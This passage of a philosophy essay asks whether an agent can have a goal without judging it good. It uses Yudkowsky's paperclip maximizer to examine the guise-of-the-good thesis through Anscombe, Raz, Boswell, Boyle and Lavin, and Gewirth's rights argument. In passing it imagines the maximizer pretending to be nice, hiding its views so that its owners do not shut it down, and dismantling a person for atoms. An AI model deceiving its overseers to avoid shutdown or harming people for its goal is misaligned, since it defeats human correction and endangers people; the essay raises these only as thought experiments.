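The probabilities are the agent's degrees of belief. The first three premises describe its options, and the fourth describes the agent itself. The rest is arithmetic. The axioms don't require the fourth premise. Yudkowsky stipulates that the maximizer's utility is linear in paperclips, so that 200 count for twice as much as 100. An agent whose utility was the square root of the number of paperclips would score A at 9 and B at about 7.1, and would pick A. It would also satisfy all four axioms, and it could agree with the maximizer on every fact about the policies.

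The four premises imply that the agent will take B, but not that it ought to or that B is better. Davidson's cook needed an evaluative premise because he had to reach an evaluative conclusion. The maximizer doesn't have to reach one, because its calculation ends in an action.

Adding a fifth premise, "Paperclips are good," leaves the expected numbers at 90 and 100, so the agent still picks B. The same is true of adding "Paperclips are bad" or "Human lives matter more than paperclips." A remark about value could affect the choice only through some fact. For example, if the factory's owners would shut it down on hearing the agent call paperclips worthless, the agent would avoid saying so. Its choice would then depend on what the owners would do, which is a question of fact.

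A sceptic might say that the fifth premise changes nothing because the evaluation was already there, just as repeating a premise doesn't alter an argument. But if the agent already believed that paperclips were good, "Paperclips are bad" would conflict with something on the list, and it doesn't.

The sceptic can answer that the evaluation was never a belief, and the arithmetic gives this answer some support. If calling paperclips good means doubling their score, the policies score 180 and 200, and the agent still picks B. But if calling them bad means making their score negative, the policies score −90 and −100, and an agent that maximizes its score picks A. The sign therefore affects the choice, and someone could say that having a plus sign is seeing paperclips as good. This is the thin sense of "good", meaning only "to be brought about", that Velleman was happy to grant. To show more than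 this, the sceptic would have to show that a plus sign amounts to an opinion about paperclips.

### Two ways to describe the agent

Yudkowsky describes the agent in two ways. In the first, "leads to more paperclips than" plays the role in the agent's reasoning that "better than" plays in ours. We may think going outside is better than staying in partly because it is sunny, and the agent likewise uses facts to apply its own ordering. We might be tempted to translate its word for that ordering as "good". In the second, which Yudkowsky thinks goes deeper, the agent has nothing that corresponds to "better". It only works out how many paperclips an action would lead to and which action would lead to a large number.

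The choice of description matters most when the agent does something terrible, such as taking a person apart to use the atoms. The first description makes it easy to imagine a rival judge who has compared human life with paperclips and chosen paperclips. We may then wonder why such an intelligent agent fails to notice that our ordering is more justified than its own, and whether its failure shows that ours isn't really more justified. One could reply that the agent has its own standard of justification, which favours paperclips. But then we can ask which standard is right, and the same argument starts again about standards instead of orderings.

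In the second description, that argument doesn't arise. Two parties disagree about value only if they give conflicting answers to some question about value, and this agent doesn't answer any. When it takes the person apart, we learn only that doing so leads to more paperclips, which the victim could accept as true. Likewise, when the agent changes its own program, it adopts whatever code it expects to lead to the most paperclips and never asks whether the code is justified. Someone watching would learn which programs are good at producing paperclips, but would get no evidence that making paperclips is as worthy a goal as kindness. Yudkowsky concludes that people can accept that such an agent is possible without being moral relativists.

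Even without the disagreement, the agent and its victim are still in conflict because they need the same atoms. In much the same way, farmers and locusts compete for crops without disagreeing about anything.

The second description leaves out the connection between the agent's answers and its actions. Two machines could both calculate that B leads to ten more paperclips than A, and one might print the result while the other starts on B. Both have answered the same factual questions, but only the machine that starts on B is pursuing paperclips, because its answers control what it does. A Humean would say that this connection between answers and actions is the agent's desire. The connection isn't a claim about anything, so it gives the agent no view about value for anyone to disagree with. But a defender of the guise of the good who accepts everything else about the agent will look for its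 evaluation in this connection.

### Which goals an agent like this could have

Such an agent could not have just any goal. Yudkowsky's test is whether we could pursue the goal ourselves if aliens paid us enough. An inconsistent goal, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd, fails.

Other goals are consistent, but we can't work out how to pursue them. SHA-512 is a standard procedure that turns any data into a string of 512 binary digits, and nobody knows how to control the result. Suppose an agent wants the result to be zero as often as possible when someone applies the procedure to a digital record of the quantum state of the universe. We know what success would be, but even if someone offered us a fortune, we could not work out which actions would make it more likely.

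Some goals also specify the agent's motive for pursuing them. Yudkowsky's example is to make paperclips for some final reason other than valuing paperclips. A more familiar example is visiting a sick aunt purely out of affection. The aliens could pay a nephew to visit her, but if he went for the money, he would not have done what they asked. An agent with such a goal can't tell whether it will succeed just by predicting what its actions will lead to, because success also depends on why it acts.

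An agent's design can also limit its goals. AIXI-tl, a theoretical design for an artificial agent, can care directly only about its own sensory data, such as a reward signal, so it would be hard to make it care about filling the world with diamonds. Yudkowsky therefore claims only that, for each workable goal, some possible agent could have it, not that every design could have every goal.

None of these limits depends on whether the goal is worth pursuing. The goal "as much suffering as possible" passes the test, and the goal about the apples would fail it even if everyone thought the result would be wonderful.

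### Goals stated in evaluative words

Suppose another agent has the goal "do whatever is good" and faces the same choice between A and B. Unlike the maximizer, it can't decide from the expected numbers of paperclips alone. It also needs an evaluative premise such as "More paperclips are better", and it might choose differently if it accepted "Paperclips are bad" instead.

People can also have goals of either kind, and Michael Smith argued in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that the difference matters morally. Lillehammer (1997) sets out Smith's argument in *Smith on Moral Fetishism*. A man can save either his wife or a stranger. He believes that it is right to save his wife, he wants to do whatever is right, and he saves her only for that reason. Smith calls this man a moral fetishist, because he basically cares about rightness and only incidentally about his wife. Philosophers say that he wants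 to do what is right *de dicto*, meaning under the description "right". A better husband wants to do what is right *de re*. He wants to save his wife, which is in fact right, without needing to think of it as right.

Smith aimed the charge at externalists, who think a person can, without being irrational, judge an act to be right and not be moved to do it. He imagines a lifelong libertarian whose friend convinces her that it is right to vote for the social democrats. If she is a good and strong-willed person, she will become motivated to vote for them. Externalists can't say that her new judgement guarantees the new motive, so according to Smith they have to say she had a standing desire to do whatever is right, which would make her a fetishist.

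Lillehammer replies that a desire to do what is right can be to a person's credit. He describes a woman who is tired of her husband and meets someone charming at a party. For the moment she doesn't care about her husband's feelings, but she wants to do what is right, and this keeps her from having an affair. In another case, a father learns that his son is a murderer who will be executed if the father goes to the police. The father thinks he ought to go, and he does. It would be strange to think less of him because he had no direct desire to send his son to his death. Bosco (2025) also disputes that the charge of fetishism defeats externalism.

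Lillehammer's cases are persuasive, but they do little to defend the man who saved his wife. A desire to do what is right is useful when affection fails, but a husband who always had to rely on it would be missing something.

Smith and Lillehammer both accept that people can have either kind of goal. The loving husband's goal is that his wife should live, and we can state it without evaluative words, just as we can state the maximizer's. So people, and not only strange machines, can have goals with purely descriptive content. If Smith is right, good people normally care about one another in this way. The husband no doubt also thinks it good that his wife should live, but that opinion is not part of his goal.

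In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) describe a trend in this field to treat moral good and evil as "nothing but further user-specified goals". Designers who want a system to act morally write a reward function for morality, or mix moral rewards in with the others, and train the system as usual. Knoks and Slavkovik call this line of thought sensible but very general.

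Knoks and Slavkovik discuss a toy problem called "Cake or Death", from a 2016 paper by Abel and colleagues. An agent doesn't know whether the ethical thing to do is to bake three people a cake or to kill them. Baking earns a reward of 1 if baking is ethical, and killing earns 3 if killing is ethical. The agent does best by first asking a companion which action is ethical and then doing it, which Abel and colleagues regard as the sensible policy. Knoks and Slavkovik object that, if we take the example literally, killing three people is the morally best action in one of the two cases. The agent responds to a reward of 3 in the same way whatever earned it. Once designers have replaced "good" with a reward function, the agent has a descriptive goal again, and the designers have done any judging of what is good.

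Knoks and Slavkovik still think we can classify such an agent's behaviour as moral or immoral if there is a distinct moral reward function to measure it against. They criticise a project that trained a system to play Pac-Man without eating ghosts, because the rewards the system learned mixed points from the game with penalties that were meant to be moral. "Cake or Death" does have a distinct moral function, which they count as a strength, although they call its moral theory very odd. Such a function therefore gives people a standard for calling the behaviour moral, but the standard may be a bad one, and the agent need not judge anything by it.

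Designers can also leave the evaluative words as they are. In *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), Askell and Carlsmith describe the character that the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to have. When they use an ethical term without further comment, they mean it to signify "whatever it normally does when used in that context", with whatever status the true metaethics gives it. They don't think Claude has to settle what "goodness" means before trying to be good, any more than people do. An agent that really adopted a goal in these terms could not decide what to do by answering descriptive questions alone.

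### Whether a programmed target is a goal

A heat-seeking missile has a target and a chess program plays to win, but most people would hesitate to say that either is motivated. The people who built them had goals, and the devices work as their builders intended. If the paperclip maximizer is just a more elaborate device of this kind, it can't show that an agent can have a goal without judging it good, because it has no goal.

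One can reply by pointing to how the maximizer behaves. If B's chance of success falls from 0.5 to 0.4, its expected number of paperclips falls to 80, and the agent switches to A. If something blocks A as well, the agent looks for another policy. Yudkowsky adds that the agent would do scientific research without any curiosity, or pretend to be nice, if it expected more paperclips as a result. Smith's dispositional account of desire fits this behavior well. It fits the missile much less well, since a missile can correct its course but will never try a completely different way of reaching its target.

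An agent's choices alone don't show how it makes them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an objection from several philosophers, including Jean Hampton, that we can represent someone with a utility function even if she doesn't have one. If her choices fit expected utility theory, we can also describe her as failing to maximize expected utility and as having degrees of belief that break the laws of probability. So an observer who saw only the maximizer's choices could not be sure that it was counting paperclips. But we specified the maximizer's calculation ourselves, so we know that it predicts numbers of paperclips and that these predictions control what it does, which is more than we usually know about why a person acts.

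An opponent could accept all of this and still say that motivation requires more. Perhaps the outcome has to matter to the agent, or the agent has to be able to question its goal and give it up, as people sometimes do when they lose their faith. Yudkowsky answers a similar complaint about the words "intelligent" and "reasonable" by saying that defining them to exclude the maximizer would not change what it does or how powerful it is. This is a good answer for an engineer worried about the machine, but philosophers also want to know whether the maximizer is in the same kind of state as a person who wants something.

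The maximizer has a goal if having one means working to bring about an outcome and choosing the means in light of one's beliefs, but not if it also requires seeing some point in the outcome. That further requirement assumes the guise of the good, so anyone who thinks the maximizer doesn't really want paperclips needs a separate argument that wanting involves more than the maximizer has.

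## The view that whatever is wanted is seen as good

Defenders of the guise of the good try to show that wanting involves more than the paperclip maximizer has. They tend to start from a premise their opponents also accept, such as that people can usually say why they are doing what they are doing. They then argue that nobody could say why they are acting without seeing some good in the action.

### From Plato to Aquinas

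In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates argues that people who want harmful things do so because they mistake them for good ones. Aristotle held that what sets an animal moving is always an object of desire, and that this object is "either the good or the apparent good". The word "apparent" is needed because people do pursue things that are bad for them.

*Goodness and Desire* (Boyle and Lavin 2010) quotes and develops an argument from Thomas Aquinas, writing in the thirteenth century. Aquinas argues that every inclination is towards something that suits the thing that has it. A plant grows towards what suits it simply because of the kind of plant it is. An animal has to perceive what it goes after, and a person can also think about it in general terms. The will is the kind of inclination that involves such thought, so it tends towards whatever the person sees as good, whether or not it is good "in very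 truth". If the maximizer has a will in this sense, it sees paperclips as good.

Oderberg (2015), in *All for the Good*, defends a modern version. He defines the good as the fulfilment of a tendency that belongs to a thing's nature, so knowledge and friendship are good for people for the same general reason that growth is good for a plant. Badness is a lack of this good, as sickness is a lack of normal functioning. Oderberg compares such lacks to holes, which depend on the matter around them. Nobody can intend to make a hole without intending to alter that matter, and he thinks similar limits apply to aiming at evil. But a man can move soil solely to make a hole. The comparison therefore suggests that a plan to do evil must involve good things somewhere, but it doesn't show that the planner is drawn to them.

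Willows (2022) complains in *Good, Actually* that both defenders and critics now neglect these metaphysical roots. The most influential modern defence starts from an ordinary question rather than from them.

### The question "Why?"

Setiya's starting question, "Why?", comes from Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). Tenenbaum illustrates which answers give the agent's own reason with the example of a man who is asked why he shot the sheriff. "I wanted to avoid arrest" answers the question. "The pressure I put on the trigger was enough to release the bullet" is also a true explanation, but it doesn't give the man's reason for shooting.

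Some answers refer to a past event, and Anscombe distinguishes those that give a motive from those that don't. A brother's murder may give a man a motive for killing the murderer, while a sudden noise may explain why a woman dropped a cup without giving her a motive. Anscombe argues that the ideas of good and harm are part of the man's motive. He thinks of his brother's death as a harm and intends to harm the murderer in return. The noise can explain why the woman dropped the cup whether or not she thought the noise was good or bad.

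One answer often leads to another question. The collector is standing in a queue because she is flying to Lyon, where she wants to buy a stamp. According to Anscombe, a full set of answers ends with a desirability characterisation, a description that shows what is desirable about the thing wanted. The thing may be pleasant or healthy, or it may help a friend. If the collector says that she enjoys looking at a complete page, it would be obtuse to ask what she wants enjoyment for.

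Bond's *On Desiring the Desirable* (1981) quotes Anscombe's two conditions for wanting something. The person must see what she wants "under the aspect of some good", and this good must "really be one of the many forms of good". A man who drinks a useless tonic for his health meets both, because he thinks it will help and health is a form of good. So Anscombe allows that people can be wrong about whether a thing has the merit they see in it, but not about whether that feature is a merit.

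The man who wants a saucer of mud fails to meet either condition. His hearer would try to find out what he sees in it, and almost any answer would do, such as that the mud is a symbol of something or that he finds it delightful. But he rejects every suggestion and insists that he just happens to want it, and by then, Anscombe thinks, his hearer no longer knows what he means by "want". Boswell (2018), in *Intelligibility and the Guise of the Good*, compares this kind of failure with the sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which is grammatical but meaningless. On that reading, the man has not reported a desire at all. "It wants as many paperclips as possible and sees nothing in them" would have the same fault, and the maximizer would be possible as a machine but not as an agent that wants things.

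That seems too strong. The sentence about green ideas gives us no idea what to expect, but if the man digs by the river, carries his saucer home and guards it from the dog, we have learned a good deal from being told that he wants it. We still don't know what he sees in the mud, but that gap in our understanding of him doesn't make the word "want" meaningless.

Boswell prefers a version of the argument about how actions make sense to the people who do them. He describes a real man, Dave, who was walking down a quiet street one night when a car approached. It occurred to Dave that he should kneel in front of it, and he did. He had not been depressed and says he had never considered suicide. The car stopped in time. When the driver demanded an explanation, Dave said he didn't know, and he still gave that answer some 25 years later.

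Dave had thought that he *should* kneel, but that bare "should" did not make sense of kneeling, even to him. Boswell bases his demand for a more substantive merit on this evidence. He adds an example from Philip Clark, in which someone spray-paints her left shoe to make it weigh slightly more than her right. We would understand if she were making a work of art about asymmetry, or if someone were going to weigh the shoes as part of a game, but she says it is neither and offers no other explanation.

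Buss (2022), in *Personal ideals and the ideal of rational agency*, explains how people usually come to see particular goods. Someone who has adopted the ideal of being a good enough daughter sees her mother's illness as a reason to visit. She doesn't normally think about the ideal itself, but having it includes assuming that this really is a good way to be. Buss allows that such an ideal can be immoral, such as being a good enough hit woman.

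Dave's case supports Anscombe's demand better than the mud does, because Dave himself felt the lack of an answer. But it supports a narrower conclusion. Dave meant to kneel and did so, though he lacked a reason of his own, and Boswell limits his claim to acting for a reason. The maximizer might always be in Dave's position, pursuing paperclips without ever acting for a reason, although unlike Dave it would not be puzzled.

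### From acting for a reason to seeing some good

Raz offers a more explicit argument, which he gives as numbered propositions. In outline:

1. People who act intentionally act for what they take to be reasons.
2. The intention with which someone acts identifies central features of those reasons.
3. A fact is a reason for an action because it shows that the action has some value.
4. So people who act intentionally do so in, and because of, a belief that there is some good in the action.

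Raz thinks we can mostly ignore the claim about identifying reasons. The argument that people act for reasons starts from the fact that they know what they are doing when they act intentionally. Such knowledge isn't enough to make what they do intentional, since a man can know that he is falling downstairs. When an agent acts intentionally, her beliefs about the action lead her to do it and guide her until it is finished. Raz takes this to suggest that, given those beliefs, she approves of the action in at least some respect. We can't identify fear by how it feels, because being afraid partly consists in believing that one is in danger. Similarly, he thinks, intending partly consists in believing that the action has something to be said for it.

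A Humean will reject the step from guidance to approval. The maximizer's beliefs about numbers of paperclips lead it to choose a policy and guide it to the end, and that description does not include approval.

Raz's "good" is also broader than the everyday word. He imagines a miner who votes against closing his colliery, though he has no hope of keeping it open. The miner says he is voting on principle, so he might well deny that his vote does any good. Raz counts being required by a principle as one way for an action to have value, so he can say that the miner believes voting has value without misreporting him. A man in the bath who slaps the water because "that's what fish do" is a harder case. Raz credits him with believing that there is something good in playing, largely because he is acting intentionally. We reason in a similar way when we assume that someone who believes his brother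 is a bachelor also believes he is unmarried. Raz grants that only someone who has already established the thesis can draw the inference about the bather.

An opponent might accept that people act for reasons but deny that reasons have to involve the good. Ben jumps because it is the only way to save his life. Asking him whether there is any good in that sounds redundant, as though "good" added nothing to the reason he had already given. Raz replies that Ben would have no reason to jump if he would land among people who would torture and then kill him. If he could survive only by betraying his colleagues to an evil regime, he would have a reason to save himself but a stronger reason not to. To treat his survival as a reason, Ben must be able to tell such situations apart, and Raz thinks this takes some understanding of value. We also count the reasons for an action by the good things it does,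 so an action that saves both a man and a beautiful painting has two reasons in its favour.

Raz limits the thesis to actions done with an "independent" intention, because people do some things intentionally but for no reason, such as stroking their hair while thinking. An independent intention is one that a person can have while not doing the thing intended, such as an intention to fly to New York next week. He also treats defective cases as exceptions, including hypnosis and kleptomania, where the goal comes from outside the person's normal powers of choice.

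Raz imagines a culture whose reasons for acting have no connection with anything we can make sense of. He says the thesis is true of its people too, simply because they use concepts and sometimes act with independent intentions. He does not discuss the maximizer, but by the same reasoning, if it uses concepts and plans next year's production, it sees some good in paperclips, however little we can see in them. Ben's case suggests the opposite. He can think of circumstances in which surviving would not be worth pursuing, whereas the maximizer has no thought of circumstances in which more paperclips would not count. Perhaps, then, it does not grasp what a reason is and has no intentions in the full sense. We could know everything about how the machine works and still not know which conclusion to draw.

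### Desires as appearances

A man may decide that another drink would do him no good at all and still want it. If wanting the drink meant believing it to be good, he would be contradicting himself. On Tenenbaum's view, desires are appearances, so the drink can still look good to him whatever he has concluded. In the same way, the two equal lines of the Müller-Lyer illusion still look unequal to someone who has measured them, and in Boyle and Lavin's comparison, a stick in a glass of water still looks bent.

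For Tenenbaum, goodness is the formal end of desire and not part of its content, so the man doesn't need to think "this drink is good", and dogs and small children can want things without the concept of goodness. He argues that the view also explains why people can be criticized for acting on bad reasons. Someone who acts for a bad reason falls short of what action aims at, just as someone who believes on poor evidence falls short of what belief aims at.

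Critics reply that the thesis is either false or trivial. If "good" means something definite, such as pleasure or knowledge, then people don't aim at it in everything they do. If it means "whatever we aim at", the thesis is trivially true. Thomas Hobbes accepted a version like this when he wrote that people call good whatever they desire. Tenenbaum thinks such versions abandon the point of the thesis. He answers the critics that a formal notion of the good can limit what counts as sensible practical reasoning without specifying which things are good. Similarly, the rule "believe what is true" doesn't specify what to believe, but it does rule out believing something because it would be nice if it were true.

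On this account, if the maximizer desires paperclips, they appear good to it, even if it has no opinion about them. That makes the thesis easy to satisfy, perhaps too easy. We call the stick's bent look an appearance because it can differ from our judgement. The maximizer makes no value judgements that could differ from how paperclips appear to it, so it is hard to see what "paperclips appear good to it" adds to "it is set to produce paperclips". Small children may also be unable to resist a biscuit that appears good to them, but they grow up into people who can.

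### Whether goodness has to be part of what the agent thinks

Boswell accepts the guise of the good but thinks views like Tenenbaum's put the goodness in the wrong place. Some defenders put it in the content of a motive, so that the agent represents the action as good much as she might believe or perceive it to be good. Others put it in the attitude, so that wanting is itself a way of regarding something as good. Boswell uses the case of Dave to object to the attitude view. If wanting something always means regarding it as good in the same general way, then it gives the agent only a general "good" or "should". Dave had that, and his action still made no sense to him. Defenders of the attitude view must therefore account for particular goods, and Boswell argues that they face a dilemma.

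Defenders of this view might say that different desires involve regarding things as good in different ways, so that to have an appetite for a cake is to regard it as *tasty*. But tastiness is a property of cakes, so someone who regards a cake as tasty is attributing a property to it. Tastiness is then part of what she represents, and the view has become one about the content of desire. This argument does not apply to belief, because truth is a property of propositions. Someone who believes that fish have gills is thinking about fish, which are neither true nor false.

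Defenders of the view might instead place the particular good in the *manner* of wanting, as Tenenbaum does. In his example, Sue throws stones at Ms. S's boat out of envy. She need not think about envy, because it shows in how the world looks to her and in what she is tempted to do. Boswell replies that Sue might not know she is envious and might think only that Ms. S needs to be humbled. Her envy would then explain her action only to us, but an action done for a reason has to make sense to the person who does it. If defenders add that Sue must be aware of the good in question, Boswell asks what that awareness could be other than having the good as part of what she thinks.

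He sums up the case in five steps:

1. If someone acts for a reason, the action makes sense to her.
2. It makes sense because she has mental access to some kind of good that the action seems to have.
3. Such access has to be conscious.
4. Whatever someone is conscious of is part of the content of her conscious state.
5. So some kind of good is part of the content of the state that makes the action make sense.

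The fourth step is open to doubt. A woman who takes off her glasses notices that everything looks blurry, but she doesn't think the street itself is blurred. She seems to be conscious of *how* she sees as well as what she sees, and perhaps people can be conscious of how they want things in the same way. Boswell could answer that she is now thinking about her own eyesight, whereas most people who want a cake are thinking about the cake. That seems true of cakes, so the dilemma is a serious objection to the attitude view, though not a refutation.

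The dilemma also applies to the maximizer. If the goodness lies in the attitude, a defender can say that the plus sign in the machine's calculation is its way of regarding paperclips as good. If the goodness has to be in the content, the maximizer does not see paperclips as good, because we know that its calculation represents only probabilities and numbers of paperclips. Boswell's account therefore implies that the maximizer never acts for a reason, but he does not say that it has no goal.

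### Living things and their ends

Boyle and Lavin think that examples will never settle the matter, because the two sides disagree about what counts as desiring something and what counts as regarding it as good. They instead examine why the thesis seems unnecessary. Many philosophers take an intentional action to be a bodily movement with the right mental causes. If that were correct, it would seem arbitrary to insist that one of those causes must involve the good.

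They object that the causes of an intentional action must include a desire to do it, and that what is desired is already an intentional action. A man who wants to go to the shop doesn't get what he wanted if a gale blows him there. So we can't use his desire to explain what intentional action is, because we need the idea of intentional action to say what he desires. This is a good objection to one theory of action, but it applies less well to final goals. The collector would have what she wanted even if an uncle left her every stamp of 1890, and the maximizer doesn't care who makes the paperclips.

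Boyle and Lavin's own argument starts from a pattern of explanation in which a larger activity explains a smaller one that serves it. For example, a cat is crouching because it is stalking a bird, and a man is mixing eggs and flour because he is baking a cake. Rain doesn't fit the pattern, since watering the plants doesn't explain why it is falling. A dryer that is shaking because it is running its spin cycle doesn't fit either, since the shaking is not a means of finishing the cycle.

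These explanations refer to something that hasn't happened yet and may never happen, because the bird may escape. Boyle and Lavin argue that to understand how they can still be true, we have to regard the cat as a member of a kind with its own tendencies. "Cats stalk birds" describes what cats do when nothing interferes. In a living thing, such tendencies also sustain one another. An animal that eats can heal, and once it has healed it can find food again. By reaching its ends, it helps to keep its kind in existence, along with the kind's tendency to pursue those ends. This gives every living thing a standard, so that a rosebush that fails to flower in season is doing badly as a rosebush.

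People fit the same pattern, but they must also know why they are acting. The baker is mixing the eggs because he is baking, and this would not be true if he didn't know it. He makes it true by accepting that baking is a reason to mix them. Boyle and Lavin argue that since explanations of this kind depend on facts about what is good for the creature, his grounds for accepting such an explanation must be connected in some way with those goods. That is why someone who keeps answering the question "Why?" eventually mentions something good.

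They admit that their argument is not decisive at several points, and the step to what the baker thinks is one of the weaker ones. People often know that something is true without knowing what its truth depends on. The baker may know exactly why he is mixing eggs and have no view, even an implicit one, about what is good for human beings.

The maximizer raises a different difficulty. "It is mining iron because it is making paperclips" fits the pattern that distinguishes the cat from the rain and the dryer, since the mining is a means to making paperclips. But the paperclips do not help keep the maximizer running. It repairs itself only because a working maximizer makes more of them, and it would melt itself down if that produced a higher total. It therefore lacks the mutually supporting powers that Boyle and Lavin require. They would apparently have to say that it pursues no goal of its own,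 and they might add that any purpose it serves belongs to the people who built it. It is more natural to conclude that something can pursue ends even if its ends do not sustain it.

### Goodness as a standard

Boyle and Lavin think goodness is the standard for answers to the question of what speaks in favour of doing something, just as truth is the standard for answers to the question of whether something is so. In their view, anyone who can tell a relevant answer from an irrelevant one implicitly grasps the standard. They don't claim that people go about thinking "this would be good". Even someone who attacks one good has to appeal to others. When Callicles, in Plato's *Gorgias*, condemns justice as slavish, he relies on the value of freedom.

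Some philosophers hold that goodness is the standard for desires but don't require the agent to be aware of it, even implicitly.

One version treats the good as the formal object of desire, meaning what desires are directed at simply because they are desires. Saemi (2015), in *Aiming at the good*, extends the thesis to cover animals and to allow people to do what they recognise as bad. He relies on a teleological account of desires and similar attitudes, which explains them by what they aim at. A heart is for pumping blood even though it represents nothing, and a desire might likewise aim at the good without representing it. If the maximizer has attitudes of this kind, they aim at the good but fail to reach it, and it could have them even while believing that paperclips are bad.

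Boswell denies that such an aim is enough for the guise of the good. He says that an agent who is unaware of her aim follows it blindly, as a physical system settles towards an attractor, the state to which it naturally tends. A marble that rolls to the bottom of a bowl, for example, doesn't see the bottom as good. The objection is fair if it is only about the name, since a guise is how something looks to someone, and an agent can have such an aim without anything looking any particular way to her.

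Another version holds that a desire is correct only if its object is good, as a belief is correct only if it is true. Hazlett (2019), in *The guise of the good and the problem of partiality*, starts from a general statement of the thesis and considers the problem that people care specially about themselves, although nobody is specially good in absolute terms. He concludes that such partial attitudes are a kind of illusion. An illusion gets something wrong, so on this approach a desire can be wrong whatever the agent's own opinions are. If a man's special concern for himself is an illusion, the maximizer's devotion to paperclips seems no better, and its goal would be incorrect.

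Milona and Schroeder, in *Desiring Under the Proper Guise*, regard widespread error of this sort as a reason to change the thesis. Suppose two mothers each want their own child to win the only prize. If each desire represents her own child's victory as the better outcome, at least one of them is mistaken, and such conflicts are very common. Milona and Schroeder think it is hard to defend the claim that a mental state represents something it nearly always gets wrong. They suggest that a desire represents certain facts as *reasons*, namely facts about which actions would help bring about what the person wants. Both mothers can then be right, because each may have reason to help her own child. For the maximizer, the fact that a policy leads to more paperclips would appear as a reason to follow it. This is closer to what the machine calculates than any opinion about the worth of paperclips, but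 it still adds something, since "B leads to more paperclips" and "that is a reason to choose B" are different claims.

The thesis might also be a generic truth, like "Birds lay eggs", which is true although male birds and chicks never lay any. Boyle and Lavin use statements of this form to describe what belongs to a kind. They say that people who do what they judge worthless can't be the normal case, and that even these people are responding to something that appears good. A purely generic version would drop the second claim, so "Agents want what they see as good" could be true even if some agents saw nothing good in what they wanted. The maximizer would then be possible but exceptional, and we would need a special explanation of how it came to be that way. Or an artificial agent may belong to another kind, in which case it would be no more an exception than a bat that bears live young is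 an exception to the truth about birds.

These weaker versions no longer contradict the claim that an agent can have a goal without judging it good. Saemi's version and a correctness condition both allow it, and a generic truth allows it in particular cases. A Humean like Smith could even agree that desires are correct only when their objects are good and still hold that desires and beliefs are separate states. Velleman must still reject the idea that desire aims at the good, because he holds that it aims at the attainable, and Hume thought that a passion can't be mistaken because it doesn't represent anything. But this dispute is about whether a goal can be wrong, and both sides can agree that the agent has one. The weaker versions also give up the explanation that made the thesis attractive to Anscombe and Boswell, because a standard the collector is unaware of can't help her see the point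 of collecting stamps.

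## The view that acting for a purpose commits the agent to valuing it

If the stamp collector believes that a set contains 300 stamps and that she owns 212 of them, she is committed to the claim that she lacks 88, even if she has never done the subtraction. Some philosophers think that having a purpose commits people to a claim about value in much the same way. They grant that the collector may never think "this is good" and that the complete set may not even look good to her. But they argue that since she acts for the sake of it, she can't consistently deny that it is good.

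### From having a purpose to having rights

Alan Gewirth made the most ambitious use of this idea in *Reason and Morality* (1978). He wanted to show that anyone who acts at all must accept a principle of human rights or contradict herself. *Gewirth’s Argument* (2021), a handout for a course in ethical theory, sets out the argument as a series of claims that each agent makes in the first person. In shortened form:

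1. I do X for purpose E.
2. E is good.
3. Whatever my purpose, I can't do without freedom and well-being, so they are necessary goods.
4. I must therefore have both.
5. I have a right to each of them.
6. Every agent with purposes has the same rights.

The second claim is meant to be weak. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)*, "good" here means only "worth achieving", by whatever criteria the agent has. In this sense, a burglar can regard a theft as good, and a glutton can regard his dinner as good even if he knows it will make him ill.

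The third claim concerns what people need whatever they are trying to do. A mountain climber and a tomato grower need different equipment, but both need to control their own behaviour, which is what Gewirth means by freedom. They also need life, health and food, which are part of well-being. To get from the fourth claim to the fifth, suppose it is permissible for other people to take these things away from me. Then it is permissible for me not to have them, which seems to conflict with my claim that I must have them. Since I make the claim simply because I am an agent with purposes, I have to accept that every other such agent can make it too.

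Gewirth argues only that the agent has to accept that E is good, without asserting it himself, and that the rest of the argument follows from the agent's own point of view. He hoped this would avoid deriving an "ought" from an "is". Strictly speaking, his conclusion is that every rational agent must *hold* that all agents have rights to freedom and well-being.

The second claim is the first evaluative one, so the argument fails at that step if someone can act for a purpose without accepting the claim. The word "must" in the fourth claim is also a problem. The paperclip maximizer must have iron in the sense that it can't make paperclips without it, but it doesn't follow that it would be wrong for us to keep iron from it.

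### What a proof assistant can check

*Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories* (Fuenmayor and Benzmüller, 2019) reconstructs Gewirth's argument in Isabelle, a program that checks whether each line of a proof follows from what comes before. Isabelle verified the whole proof.

The step from acting on a purpose to its being good enters the proof as an axiom:

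$$\forall a\, \forall P\; \big(\text{ActsOnPurpose}(a, P) \rightarrow \text{Good}(a, P)\big)$$

If an agent acts on a purpose, then that purpose is good for the agent. There are two more axioms about goodness. If a purpose is good for an agent and the agent needs something to achieve it, then having that thing is also good for the agent. And if something is possible and necessarily good for an agent, then it ought to be so, given that it is necessarily good for the agent.

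An axiom is a starting assumption, so Isabelle does not check whether it is true. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller present these axioms as fixing the meanings of Gewirth's terms, and say that they are not trying to defend his theory. They used a second program to search for a situation in which all the axioms hold, and it found one with a single individual and two possible worlds. This shows that the axioms are consistent, but consistent axioms can still be false.

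The exercise was still worth doing because it exposed premises that Gewirth had left unstated. These include the axiom that leads from goodness to "ought" and an amended form of the principle that "ought" implies "can", according to which whatever ought to be so also *ought* to be possible. Someone who rejects the conclusion now has a complete list of the assumptions they could reject.

The formal version also makes it easier to see how much depends on the meaning of "good", which the axioms constrain but do not define. The proof works only if "good" means the same thing in the first and third axioms. If we read "*P* is good for *a*" as "*a* aims at *P*", the first axiom is trivially true, even of the maximizer, and the second is also true of it, since it aims at whatever it needs for making paperclips. But the third then moves from what an agent necessarily aims at to what ought to be so,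 and Hume demanded a reason for that kind of step. If we instead give "good" a richer meaning, so that calling something good already counts in favour of bringing it about, the third axiom becomes more plausible but the first becomes doubtful.

### Contempt and indifference

Gewirth did argue for the first step, saying that an agent who did not regard his goal as worth pursuing "would not unforcedly choose to move from quiescence or nonaction to action". Adrian Piper quotes this passage in *The Problem of Moral Justification*, a chapter of her book *Rationality and the Structure of the Self*, and replies that being motivated to pursue a goal does not show that the agent regards it as worth pursuing. He may feel contempt for the goal, and for himself for pursuing it. Or he may be neutral, and find it interesting that he has the goal without finding the goal itself interesting.

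A man might spend his evenings following a feud between two celebrities, even though he thinks the feud is worthless and despises himself for caring how it ends. Gewirth could say that the man is acting under a compulsion, so he isn't acting freely and isn't an agent in the required sense. But if the man puts his phone down as soon as a friend calls, he doesn't seem to be under much of a compulsion.

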